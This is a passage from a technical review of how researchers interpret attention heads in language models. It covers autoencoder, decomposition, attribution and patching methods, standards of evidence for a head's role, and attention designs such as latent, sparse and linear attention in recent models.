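Kissane and colleagues looked at the ten features that belonged most strongly to each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. In only 14 heads were all ten closely related, so they estimated that about 90% of the heads have at least two functions. They tested one of these heads, 10.2, without the autoencoder. It seemed to copy digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and to predict the random-looking characters at the end of some web addresses. Removing it hurt performance on both tasks more than removing any other head in its layer.

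The 90% figure is less certain than this test of a single head. It depends on people judging which features belong together, and ten features may be too few to reveal a common theme. A head like the one for answer selection could easily count as polysemantic because its features concern different subjects.

The features also helped explain why GPT-2 small has several induction heads that seem to do the same thing. In repeated random text, head 5.5 gave an average weight of about 0.7 to the token that induction predicts, even when only one preceding token matched. Head 5.1 gave it less than 0.3 with one matching token and more than 0.7 with longer matches. Kissane and colleagues then changed ordinary passages with longer matches so that only one token still matched. Head 5.1's weight fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

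Kissane and colleagues also filled a gap in Wang and colleagues' account of how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, which had not explained how the circuit's early heads represent the position of the repeated name. The features suggested that these heads represent whether the name came before or after "and" in a phrase such as "Mary and John". When the researchers changed the names and their positions but kept this order, the correct name retained 93% of its advantage, measured against removing the heads' outputs. Changing only "and" to "alongside" reduced this to 43%.

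Sparse autoencoders of this kind show what a layer outputs, but not why its heads attended where they did. Their reconstructions are also incomplete. When Kissane and colleagues replaced a layer's output in GPT-2 small with its reconstruction, they recovered between 76% and 99% of the prediction quality lost by removing that output entirely, depending on the layer.

### Thousands of narrow heads

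Low-rank sparse attention replaces the heads in an attention layer with many much simpler ones. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained these replacements for the attention layers of Pythia-160M and Llama 3.1 8B. In Pythia, about 6,000 narrow heads replaced the 12 ordinary heads in a layer, with only 64 active for any token. Each narrow head reads one direction of the residual stream and writes in one direction, so its output is a single number times a fixed vector. Unlike an autoencoder feature, it also has its own attention pattern.

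The narrow heads included more specific versions of known heads. One performed induction only for the word "you", and two ordinary heads contributed to it almost equally. He and colleagues found that about 25% of the narrow heads corresponded to several ordinary heads, which they regard as evidence of attention superposition. In the "you" example, however, both ordinary heads were already known to perform induction, so the function was not hidden.

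In Llama 3.1 8B, the method showed three narrow heads bringing information about the first number in the prompt "36+62=" to the last token. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Together, these responses identify the number as 36, since no other number meets all three conditions.

The method is weaker at explaining where heads attend. Making the queries and keys much shorter hurt performance, so He and colleagues kept them at full length and let groups of 64 or 128 narrow heads share them. All the heads in a group therefore have the same attention pattern, although some have no obvious connection in meaning. Most of the narrow heads were never active, and early attempts to find query or key composition between them failed. A function that needs many output directions, such as copying any word, also has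 to be split among many narrow heads. Luger and colleagues think some of these functions might be better understood as one unit, which may be why the answer-selection head is so hard to describe.

### Splitting the weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divided the model's matrices instead of its outputs. They wrote each matrix as a sum of simple matrices, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. Training favoured sums in which only a few of these parts are needed for any given token, and required that removing the others, in any combination, leave the model's predictions nearly unchanged. To enforce this, they searched automatically during training for the combinations whose removal was most harmful.

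A layer's query matrices can be stacked into one matrix, so a single part of that matrix can span more than one head. In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, Bushnaq and colleagues found that the parts of the attention matrices typically spanned several heads, and they used these parts to describe functions such as attending to the previous token. This is further evidence that heads share work, but it does not prove superposition, because each of those heads might still be understandable alone.

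The model used about 10,000 parts in total, and an average token needed 205. With only those parts, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94 nats, a level that the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition could roughly withstand a 20-step search for a harmful combination of supposedly unnecessary parts to remove, but a longer search could find combinations whose removal did much more damage.

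*Weights Read and Write Features*, also from 2026, applies a related method to the heads that choose between two names. Ablating the parts of a duplicate-token head that respond mainly to "John" greatly weakened the head's attention from the second "John" to the first. But the researchers found no part specific to "Mary", the name the circuit copies.

### Explaining why a head attends where it does

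QK attributions split an attention score into contributions from pairs of features. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from a sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream, which describes the vector at each token as

$$x_i = \sum_a f_a(i)\, u_a + b + e_i$$

Here $u_a$ is the direction of feature $a$, $f_a(i)$ is its strength at token $i$, $b$ is a constant vector and $e_i$ is the error. Substituting this into the formula for the score gives

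$$\sqrt{d_k}\, s_{ij} = \sum_a \sum_c f_a(i)\, f_c(j)\; u_a W_{QK} u_c^{\top} + \text{terms that contain } b \text{ or } e$$

Each term in the double sum belongs to one feature at the query token and one at the key token. For example, if the two features have strengths of 2 and 3 and $u_a W_{QK} u_c^{\top}$ is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the sum. A negative term lowers the score. The score is exactly the sum of these terms and the constant and error terms.

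Kamath and colleagues used this method on the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The heads that attended from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" did so partly because "Sally" is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the keys of the 3% to 10% of heads that were most involved, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally".

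In a similar prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue", two matches contributed separately to the same score. "Mary" in the query matched "the token after Mary" in the key, and features for the name of an aunt or uncle matched each other. An attention pattern would show only one large weight on "Sue", without revealing its two causes.

The method also revealed heads that check whether two things match. When the model was asked whether a banana is yellow, one group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" if the two matched, and another group did so if they did not match. Replacing the feature for yellow with one for red in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", apparently because the model detected numbers that are 5 apart. There was no clear sign that it first calculated the sum. Like the answer-selection head, these heads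 may apply one general function to different features rather than perform several functions.

QK attributions explain the score of one pair of tokens, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens, which researchers still have to search by hand. The error terms can hide important information. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, Kamath and colleagues could see that heads attended to a "correct answer" feature at "1945", but errors prevented them from fully tracing how the model had computed that feature. The formula also needs changes for models that use rotary position embedding.

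### Replacing heads with short programs

Some researchers have asked how much of a head's behaviour a simple description can reproduce, rather than looking for smaller parts. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) showed a language model examples of a head's attention patterns and asked it to write a Python program that predicts those patterns from the text alone. They did this for all 1,664 heads in four models, for about $150 in total. They then chose the best program for each head from the whole collection, including programs written for other heads.

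To score a program, they compared its weights $\hat{\alpha}_{ij}$ with the real ones:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(\alpha_{ij}, \hat{\alpha}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(\alpha_{ij}, \hat{\alpha}_{ij})}$$

For example, if a token's real weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the program predicts 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the overlap is 0.7 / 1.3, or 54%. Hayes and colleagues report an average overlap for GPT-2 small of 69% in their main text and 61% in an appendix. BERT was harder to imitate than the left-to-right models.

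They then ran the models with programs in place of the real attention patterns, starting with the heads that the programs imitated best. The heads kept their own value and output matrices, so the programs determined only where the heads attended. Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on simple children's stories, the kind of text used to write the programs. On multiple-choice tests of science and common sense, 30% to 40% of the heads could be replaced without significantly lowering the models' scores.

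Many of the best-imitated heads attend mostly to the first token, and such heads often contribute little, so these figures do not mean that programs explain a third of what attention contributes. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, replacing up to about a quarter of the heads with programs was no better for perplexity than switching them off. On the multiple-choice tests, the two methods gave nearly the same results until about a third of the heads were replaced or switched off in TinyLlama, and about half in GPT-2 small. The programs did better than switching heads off once the replacements reached heads that mattered more. In GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 3B, they also raised perplexity less at every level of replacement tested.

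A program given only the text has trouble with cases like the word "a" in the passage about Zambia, because it would have to infer what earlier heads had written at that position.

### Predicting heads from their averages

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, used an even simpler description, which needs no program. For each head, they measured how much attention one vocabulary entry, $s$, gives another, $t$, on average in texts that contain both. They call this average $W_{st}$. They also measured $\mu_t$, the average vector that the head copies from $t$. Leaving aside repeated tokens, their prediction for the head's output at $s$ in a new text is

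$$\hat{z} = \sum_t \frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t'} W_{st'}}\, \mu_t$$

where both sums run over the vocabulary entries in the text so far. If "it" gives "chicken" an average weight of 0.3 and "road" 0.1, and the text contained only these two words, the predicted weights would be 0.75 and 0.25. The order of the words makes no difference, and neither does anything that earlier heads have written at "chicken" in this particular text.

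Adler and colleagues replaced the output of every head with this prediction whenever the current token was one of the 1,000 most common. In Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, this affected 65% of positions. During roughly the first 100 training steps, the loss fell by more than 3 nats, but the replacement changed it by only a few thousandths of a nat. At that stage, the models were learning without using word order or other details of the context. The difference in loss began to widen after step 128 and grew sharply as induction heads formed, at about the same point in training for all three sizes.

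In fully trained models, the replacement was costly. The table shows the average increase in loss, in nats, for different kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens with a repeated sequence | 9.19 | 14.01 |
| A task to infer from five examples | 9.90 | 18.02 |
| Ordinary web text | 2.36 | 2.36 |
| Random tokens without a repetition | −0.82 | 2.00 |

A loss increase of 2.36 nats makes the correct next token about 11 times less probable, measured by the geometric mean. Averages therefore cannot replace attention in a trained model, and they fail most when the answer depends on a pattern in the prompt. The result for Gemma-2 on ordinary text is harder to interpret, because the loss rose almost as much on random tokens, where context cannot help. Part of the increase may occur because later layers receive vectors unlike their usual inputs.

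The difference between a head's real output and the prediction can also show which heads depend most on context. Adler and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by a version of this difference averaged over many texts. From the circuit for choosing between names, the top 20 included three of the four induction heads and five of the 11 name movers and backups. Another five, in the second and third layers, mainly pass on the absolute position of the token they attend to.

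A head's output can differ from the prediction because the head attends to unexpected tokens, or because the tokens it attends to carry unusual information in this text. For induction heads, the difference came mostly from where they attended. On ordinary text, unexpected attention accounted for about 60% of the average difference in both GPT-2 small and Gemma-2 2B. The rest came from the contents of the vectors the heads read, which earlier layers had already changed to fit the context.

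## What counts as evidence for a head's role (2023 to 2026)

Researchers have used different kinds of experiments to assign roles to heads. Some researchers removed the head, some read information from its output, and some copied that output into another run of the model. A head can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a claim about its role depends on which tests it passed.

### Four kinds of evidence

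Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, arranges the evidence in four steps, from weakest to strongest:

1. Necessity: removing the head hurts the task. The head matters, but for an unknown reason.
2. Decodability: a simple classifier can tell from the head's output which task the prompt sets. The information is there, but the model may not use it.
3. Repair: after an ablation, putting the head's original output back into the same prompt restores performance. Restoring it at only some tokens shows where the model needs it.
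4. Transfer: moving the head's output into a prompt that asks for something else makes the model carry out the first prompt's task.

Suppose a head only passes on the words "after" and "before" in questions about clock times. A classifier could use the head's output to tell addition from subtraction, and removing the head might well hurt the answers, but neither result would show that the head selects the operation.

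### Testing transfer in three models

Quirke tested heads in the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The tests used 25 prompts for each of five kinds of task: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times. For each model and task, Quirke selected the five heads whose removal hurt that task most compared with the others.

A classifier given the combined outputs of the five heads identified the kind of task with 76% to 93% accuracy. But random heads from the same layers separated the tasks at least as clearly, so this result is only weak evidence that the selected heads are special.

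The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, though these included every model and every task. Quirke saved a head's output on a source prompt and inserted it into a target prompt that asked for a different operation. To count as a transfer, the patch had to change which answer the model ranked first, and it had to favour the source prompt's answer more than these controls did:

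- A source prompt with the same operation as the target. If its answer gains as much, the patch is not carrying a new operation.
- A source prompt with a different operation but the same answer as the target. An equal effect here suggests that the patch carries something about the answer or the prompt in general.
- The target prompt itself. Inserting the head's own output should change nothing, which checks that the patching works properly.

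### The time-arithmetic case

Qwen's five heads for clock times looked like good candidates. Removing all of them lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats, dividing its probability by about 6.5. The largest loss on any other task was 0.486 nats.

The leading head was head 0.0, the first head in the first layer. After removing only this head, Quirke restored its output at the prompt's tokens, which repaired 82% of the damage. Restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired 6%. The model therefore relied on the head mainly while processing the prompt, which is when it would have to identify the operation.

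Suppose the target prompt asks for the time three hours before 5:00 and the source prompt asks for the time three hours after it. If the head's output carried "add", inserting it should move the model from 2:00 towards 8:00. On such prompts, the patch raised the log-probability of the source answer by 1.209 nats. But when the source prompt asked for the same operation as the target, the source answer gained more, 1.338 nats. Impossible answers and answers in the wrong format also gained. The head's output seems to carry general information about the source prompt, and without the same-operation control, the 1.209-nat gain could have been mistaken for a transfer of addition.

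The table shows other heads that passed the repair test. A repair above 100% means the score ended slightly higher than before the ablation.

| Model and task | Head | Damage repaired | Gain of the source answer, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | 0.0 | 82% | 1.209 (same-operation control: 1.338) |
| Llama, digits | 0.5 | 100% | 0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | 8.11 | 95% | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparison | 6.4 | 104% | −0.015 |
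| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 102% | 0.001 |
| Mistral, comparison | 8.1 | 95% | 0.126 (controls moved about as much) |

None of these heads transferred an operation. Qwen's leading head for arithmetic, 23.12, mattered while the model was producing the answer, not while it was reading the question. Removing the head turned 9.2% of arithmetic answers from right to wrong, but it did the same to up to 10.0% of answers on other tasks, so the head was not specific to arithmetic.

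### What the failed transfers leave open

The results rule out the possibility that any one of these heads holds an instruction such as "add" that works in any prompt. The models might still have such an instruction, carried by several heads together or located in the MLPs or the residual stream.

Some head outputs do transfer, including those that form function vectors. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* reports that a vector built from the outputs of ten heads raised GPT-J's accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%, averaged over six tasks. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. When the prompt was 'The word "x", means', with a real word in place of x, GPT-J gave the word's opposite 55.2% of the time with the vector and 1.5% without it.

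Quirke used a function vector to check whether the method could detect a transfer. In Qwen, the vector raised the success rate on comparison tasks from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt did not specify the task. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison, the vector never succeeded. A function vector can apparently supply a missing instruction but not override an existing one, and Quirke's tests on heads required overriding one.

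Quirke also trained three copies of a two-layer model to add and subtract. One copy stored the operation compactly in the residual stream, and an intervention there raised the rate of switching to the other operation from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the best control. The other two copies did not store the operation this way. Overruling an instruction is therefore possible in at least one small model, but nobody has shown that the test would detect a head that could do it in a large model. Quirke therefore treats the failed transfers as limits on what the evidence supports, not as proof that the heads lack the function.

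### Removing the wrong numbers

Even the first step can go wrong, because the program may not actually remove the head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this error in existing code for GPT-2 small. The code set 64 of the 768 entries in the attention part's final output to zero, wrongly treating those entries as belonging to a single head.

Heads have separate entries only before the output projection. In the earlier example with two heads, head 1 contributed 4 to the first entry of the output and head 2 contributed 2, so removing head 1 should leave 2. The faulty code would set that entry to 0, which also removes head 2's contribution, and it would leave head 1's contributions to most other entries in place.

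Huang compared the two methods on a task in which the model is given four words, then the first three again, and must produce the fourth. The effects measured by the two methods were almost uncorrelated across the 144 heads (0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. The same was true in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, where the correlation was 0.001. One faulty program doesn't show how common the error is in published work, but researchers can catch it with a simple check that the ablation sets the chosen head's entries to zero before the projection and changes no others.

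The measured effect of removing a head can also depend on what replaces its output. A head's output for a token is its average output plus a deviation from that average. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out that replacing the output with zero removes both, while replacing it with the average removes only the deviation. A large effect from zeroing may therefore mean only that later layers need the average. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists other replacements, such as the head's output on another prompt or the constant that least harms the model's predictions. Sometimes the choice makes little difference. When Bair and colleagues removed the five maths heads from Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on word problems fell by 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 with averages.

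### Measures that cannot move, and fair comparisons

A measure that is already near its limit can fail to show the damage from removing a head. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of Huang's copying prompts right and 0% of a set of additions, so its accuracy on the additions could not fall. On the copying task, removing a head might lower the probability of the correct word from 0.9 to 0.5. The word would still rank first, so accuracy would not change, but its log-probability would fall by 0.59 nats. Huang therefore used log-probability to rank the heads.

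Picking the five heads with the largest effects also favours heads whose effects were large partly by chance on the chosen examples. To avoid this, Huang selected heads on half of the copying prompts and tested them on the other half. Removing one of the five worsened prediction by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of either kind matched the selected five.

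These heads clearly matter for copying, but their role may not be specific to it. Removing them also hurt the additions, and the difference between the two effects was not reliably larger than for random heads (p = 0.078). The result was weaker still in a larger run (p = 0.274) but clear in DistilGPT2. Although an induction-style task singled out these five heads, three are in the first layer of GPT-2 small, so they can't be induction heads, which depend on an earlier layer.

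Testing heads one at a time can also understate what they do together. When Xu removed four first-layer heads from one model, accuracy on a test task fell from 84.3% to 15.1%. Removing the same heads one at a time lowered accuracy by between 1.2 and 24.7 points each, a total of only 36.6. Removing four other heads from the same layer did not lower accuracy.

### How patching choices change the result

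Activation patching needs a corrupted prompt, a measure of the effect and a choice of which words to change. Zhang and Nanda (2023) varied all three in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. One test case was the circuit in GPT-2 small that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They either swapped the second "John" for "Mary" or added random noise to its vector, then restored one head's output at a time.

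The two methods identified different sets of heads. Noise also disrupted the circuit itself. Name movers normally gave the correct name an average weight of 0.58, but with noise they split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). One duplicate-token head, which normally helps, appeared to do harm. Swapping names avoids this disruption because the result is still a normal sentence.

Zhang and Nanda missed one of the two negative name movers when they measured probability after a swap. The correct name's probability was already down to 0.03, so restoring a head that lowers it could barely reduce it further. Measuring the difference between the two names' logits did reveal the head. They also missed most of the name movers when they changed the second "John", but changing the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all three with almost every technique. They recommend swapping similar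 words, measuring logit differences and trying several choices of words.

### Patching one direction

Researchers often want to know which part of a vector carries some information, so they patch a single direction $v$ of length 1 instead of the whole vector. If $x_A$ is the vector from the source prompt and $x_B$ the one from the target, the patched vector is

$$x_B' = x_B + (v \cdot x_A - v \cdot x_B)\,v$$

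Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can succeed through a route the model does not normally use. Their simplest example is a network that turns an input $x$ into the vector $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs 0 times the first entry, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The output always equals the input and comes entirely from the third entry.

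Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the vector $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch seems to have changed the input from 1 to 5, but the third entry is still 1. The two inputs differ in the first entry, which has no effect on the output, and the patch used that difference to make the second entry nonzero, when it is normally always zero.

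They found a similar case in GPT-2 small's circuit for names. Patching a learned direction inside an MLP reduced the correct name's advantage by 46.7%, which suggested that the MLP carried the position of the repeated name. Without the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output, the reduction was 13.5%. Patching the whole MLP slightly increased the advantage. A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks, with reductions of 140.7%, 127.5% and 123.6%, and the inhibition heads write to it. (A reduction of more than 100% means that the wrong name came out ahead on average.)

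In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the check can reject a correct answer. In the small network, it would also reject the third entry, because removing the part that cannot affect the output leaves only 20% of the patch's effect. They add that patching the MLP direction changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, and they think such effects reflect how information is spread over a vector and are not illusions. The first objection is sound, but it does not explain why patching one direction in the MLP had an effect that patching the whole MLP did not.

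Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, make that comparison the standard. They proved that when a vector is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. If one part moves the answer by 3 and the whole moves it by 1, the other parts must move it by about −2, so a larger effect is not better evidence. At one word of a film review, patching the whole vector produced about 10% of the effect of switching the review, while patching a learned direction produced 86%. In their experiments, most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the whole vector's effect instead of rewarding larger effects.

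The remaining question is how often patches work through routes the model does not normally use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push a model's vectors outside their normal range, sometimes harmlessly. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden routes in four language models and found that interventions along learned directions readily worked through them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% on one grammar task, but only when they excluded the directions the model normally uses from the search. Their test often misses routes in which every neuron stays within its usual range, so the true shares could be higher.

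### A checklist for claims about a head

- Look for an intervention. The dispute of 2019 showed that an attention pattern alone does not establish what a model used.
- Check that the ablation acted before the output projection, and what replaced the head's output.
- If removing the head had little effect, consider self-repair and heads that do the same job. A test that removes them together is more informative.
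- Check that the measure had room to move in both directions.
- Compare the effect with that of other heads in the same layer, on examples that played no part in choosing the head, and on other tasks.
- If the researchers patched a learned direction, compare its effect with that of patching the whole vector.
- If the claim is that the head carries an operation or a task, look for a transfer to another prompt that beats same-operation and same-answer controls.
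- Limit the claim to the kind of text tested, since the head may do something else in ordinary text.

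## How the look-up was redesigned, from shared keys to repeated layers (2019 to 2026)

Much of the evidence about heads comes from GPT-2 small, where every head has its own keys and values and can weigh every earlier token. Few of the large models released in 2026 work this way in all their layers. With a million tokens of text, storing separate keys and values for every head takes too much memory, and comparing each new query with every earlier key takes too much computation. Developers have therefore changed what a head compares its query with. Some have also changed how layers pass on their results.

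### Shared and compressed keys and values

In 2019 Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, proposed multi-query attention, in which all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values. Each head still has its own query and attention pattern. Grouped-query attention, a compromise from 2023, divides the heads into groups that each share one set. Tan, Chen and colleagues describe it in *HydraHead* (2026) as the predominant choice in modern models.

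Sharing key and value matrices limits how much the heads in a group can differ. If heads 1 and 2 share $W_K$ and $W_V$, their QK circuits are $W_Q^1 W_K^{\top}$ and $W_Q^2 W_K^{\top}$, and their OV circuits are $W_V W_O^1$ and $W_V W_O^2$. Both heads read the same part of each earlier token's vector, but they can use different queries to score it and write what they copy in different directions.

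Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of model designs, lists a model for coding agents from October 2026 with 33 billion parameters. Each of its 52 layers has 56 query heads but only 8 sets of keys and values, so the model stores a seventh of the keys and values it would need if every head had its own set.

Multi-head latent attention, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, stores one short vector for each token in each layer. Every head computes its own key and value from that vector. S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, give the steps, which in the notation used so far are

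$$c_j = \text{Norm}(x_j W_D), \qquad k_j^h = [\,c_j W_{UK}^h,\; p_j^h\,], \qquad v_j^h = c_j W_{UV}^h$$

The matrix $W_D$ compresses token $j$'s vector $x_j$ into $c_j$, and head $h$ has two matrices that expand $c_j$. The short piece $p_j^h$ comes directly from $x_j$, and the model rotates it to encode position. Apart from this piece, a head can use only the information about token $j$ that remains in $c_j$.

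Compression can save a lot of memory. *Kimi K3*, a guide from the developers of SGLang, software for running language models, gives figures for a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. In each latent-attention layer, the compressed vector takes up about 1.1 kilobytes per token, while separate keys and values for the layer's 96 heads would take up 48 kilobytes.

### Windows and selected tokens

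A local window limits how far back a head can attend. The model masks tokens outside the window, just as it masks later tokens. In one 70-layer version of Xiaomi's MiMo, 60 layers have a window of 128 tokens and 10 have full attention. Information can still travel further than one window if several layers relay it. Three layers with windows of 128 tokens can carry it up to 381 tokens. By then it has been mixed with information from other tokens several times, so the last head can't pick out the original token.

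Some designs use different head sizes in the two kinds of layer. Domyn Edge, a small model from October 2026, has heads of dimension 64 in its window layers and 256 in its full-attention layers. This fits the earlier finding that models with wide heads are better at retrieval.

Sparse attention keeps distant tokens within reach but limits how many a head can weigh at once. A small additional component, the indexer, scores the earlier tokens and selects a set $T_i$ for the current token $i$, often of up to 2,048 positions. The ordinary heads then compute their weights within that set:

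$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \in T_i} e^{s_{im}}} \quad \text{for } j \in T_i, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = 0 \quad \text{otherwise}$$

If the indexer leaves out "chicken" when the model processes "it", no head using that selection can attend to "chicken", however well its query matches the key. The model still stores the keys and values of unselected tokens, because the indexer may select them for the next token, so sparse attention saves computation but not memory. Some models, including Tencent's Hy4, reuse one selection in several layers, so the heads in those layers can attend only to the same set of tokens.

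### Linear attention

Linear attention does not keep separate keys and values at all. If a head weighted each value by the plain dot product of query and key, without softmax, its output could be rearranged:

$$\sum_{j \le i} (q_i \cdot k_j)\, v_j \;=\; q_i \sum_{j \le i} k_j^{\top} v_j \;=\; q_i S_i$$

The matrix $S_i$ does not depend on the query, so the model can add each token's key and value to it once and then discard them. In Kimi K3, this matrix has 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers per head, as many as the ordinary keys and values of 64 tokens. It stays the same size when the text grows to a million tokens.

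The disadvantage is that the matrix doesn't store each token separately. In the earlier worked example, an ordinary head at "it" could compare its query with "chicken" and "road" separately, but a linear head reads from a matrix in which both are already added together. SGLang gives an example in which the matrix holds two keys of length 1, 60 degrees apart. A query equal to the first key returns the first value plus half of the second, because the dot product of the two keys is 0.5. Only perpendicular keys avoid this interference, and there can be at most 128 of them in 128 dimensions.

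Simple addition also cannot replace outdated information. If a key first comes with the value 1 and later with the value 4, the matrix returns 5. A method called DeltaNet first reads what the matrix already returns for the key and then writes only a correction:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, k_t^{\top}\,(v_t - k_t S_{t-1})$$

With a key of length 1 and $\beta_t = 1$, the matrix now returns 4. With $\beta_t = 0.5$, it returns 2.5, halfway between the old value and the new one. The model computes $\beta_t$ from the current token.

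Kimi Delta Attention, the version in Kimi K3, also lets old information fade. Before the correction, it multiplies each row of the matrix by its own number between 0 and 1. *Gated DeltaNet*, an earlier method, multiplies the whole matrix by a single number, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains. Separate numbers let a head discard some kinds of information quickly and keep others for longer.

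This fading also encodes word order, because older information has faded over more steps. Kimi K3 therefore uses no position vectors or rotations, even in its full-attention layers.

A linear head has no attention pattern in the usual sense. In the simplest version, we can treat $q_i \cdot k_j$ as the weight on token $j$, but these weights can be negative and need not sum to one. In DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, an earlier token's contribution also depends on the tokens after it, which may have overwritten or weakened the information it stored.

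### Counting the look-ups in Kimi K3

The model card for Moonshot's Kimi K3 lists 93 layers with 96 attention heads each. Multiplying layers by query heads gives 93 × 96 = 8,928 head operations per token, nearly as many as GPT-3. But 69 of the layers use Kimi Delta Attention, and their 6,624 head operations read from fixed-size matrices. Only the other 24 layers, which use latent attention, let a token weigh every earlier token individually. They account for 24 × 96 = 2,304 head operations, about a quarter of the total.

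The layers repeat a pattern of three linear-attention layers followed by one full-attention layer, with one more full-attention layer at the end. SGLang estimates that a text of a million tokens would need about 105 gigabytes of memory on each processor if all 93 layers used latent attention. The 24 full-attention layers need about 27 gigabytes, at 27 kilobytes per token. The linear layers add about 54 megabytes, regardless of text length.

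Moonshot released the weights of a successor, K3.1 Pro, on November 4, 2026. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, it keeps the 69 linear layers and switches the other 24 to sparse attention. For each token, an indexer selects up to 2,048 positions that the sparse layers can attend to. K3.1 Pro still performs 8,928 head operations per token, but none of them can weigh every token in a long text.

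With a million tokens stored, K3's 24 layers compare queries and keys about 2.3 billion times for each new token. In K3.1 Pro, the same heads make about 4.7 million comparisons. The indexer's own 32 heads must still score the earlier tokens, which adds about 770 million comparisons if each of the 24 layers runs the indexer separately. Memory per token rises from 27 to 33 kilobytes, presumably because the indexer needs stored keys too.

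| Model | Layers × heads | Head operations per token | What the heads read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 93 × 96 | 8,928 | 2,304 can weigh every earlier token; 6,624 read a fixed-size matrix |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 × 96 | 8,928 | 2,304 can weigh up to 2,048 selected tokens; 6,624 read a fixed-size matrix |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61 × 128 | 7,808 | Mainly compressed entries |
| The 33-billion-parameter coding model | 52 × 56 | 2,912 | All can weigh every earlier token |
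| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 × 16 | 448 | All can weigh every earlier token |

Latent attention keeps a separate short vector for every token, but each entry in DeepSeek-V4-Pro combines several neighbouring tokens, so a large weight on an entry doesn't show which of those tokens mattered. The coding model has about 1% of K3's parameters but more head operations that can weigh every earlier token (2,912 compared with 2,304), so the number of head operations is a poor guide to how closely a model can examine its text.

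### Running the same layers twice

A model can also perform more look-ups without more layers. GLM-5.4, a model from November 2026, has 78 layers. A token goes through layers 1 to 26, then through layers 27 to 54 twice, then through layers 55 to 78, for a total of 26 + 2 × 28 + 24 = 106 layer applications.

On the second pass, each head has the same matrices but receives a different vector, so it computes a new query and can attend to different tokens. A head in layer 30 can now use layer 50's output from the first pass, or its own. Composition is therefore no longer limited to heads using the output of earlier layers.

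On the second pass, according to Raschka, each of the 28 layers attends to the keys and values it selected on the first pass and to new ones for a window of 128 tokens. For distant tokens, the second pass therefore uses keys and values stored on the first. This saves memory, but a result computed at a distant token on the second pass can reach the current token only through the window or through later layers. Each pass also has a gate that controls how much of its output enters the residual stream.

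Inkling 2 Mini runs its middle 12 layers three times, which gives 48 layer applications from 24 layers. With 24 query heads per layer, it performs 1,152 head operations per token using 576 distinct heads. Each pass starts from the output of the first six layers, and the second and third passes also receive a message from the pass before it.

Repeated layers might help with questions that need several steps, since the same look-up can be useful at more than one step. Csordás and colleagues' experiment with repeated layers suggests this, but it used a small model trained on maths problems. In a general language model, extra passes could also refine a guess.

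### Weighing the outputs of earlier layers

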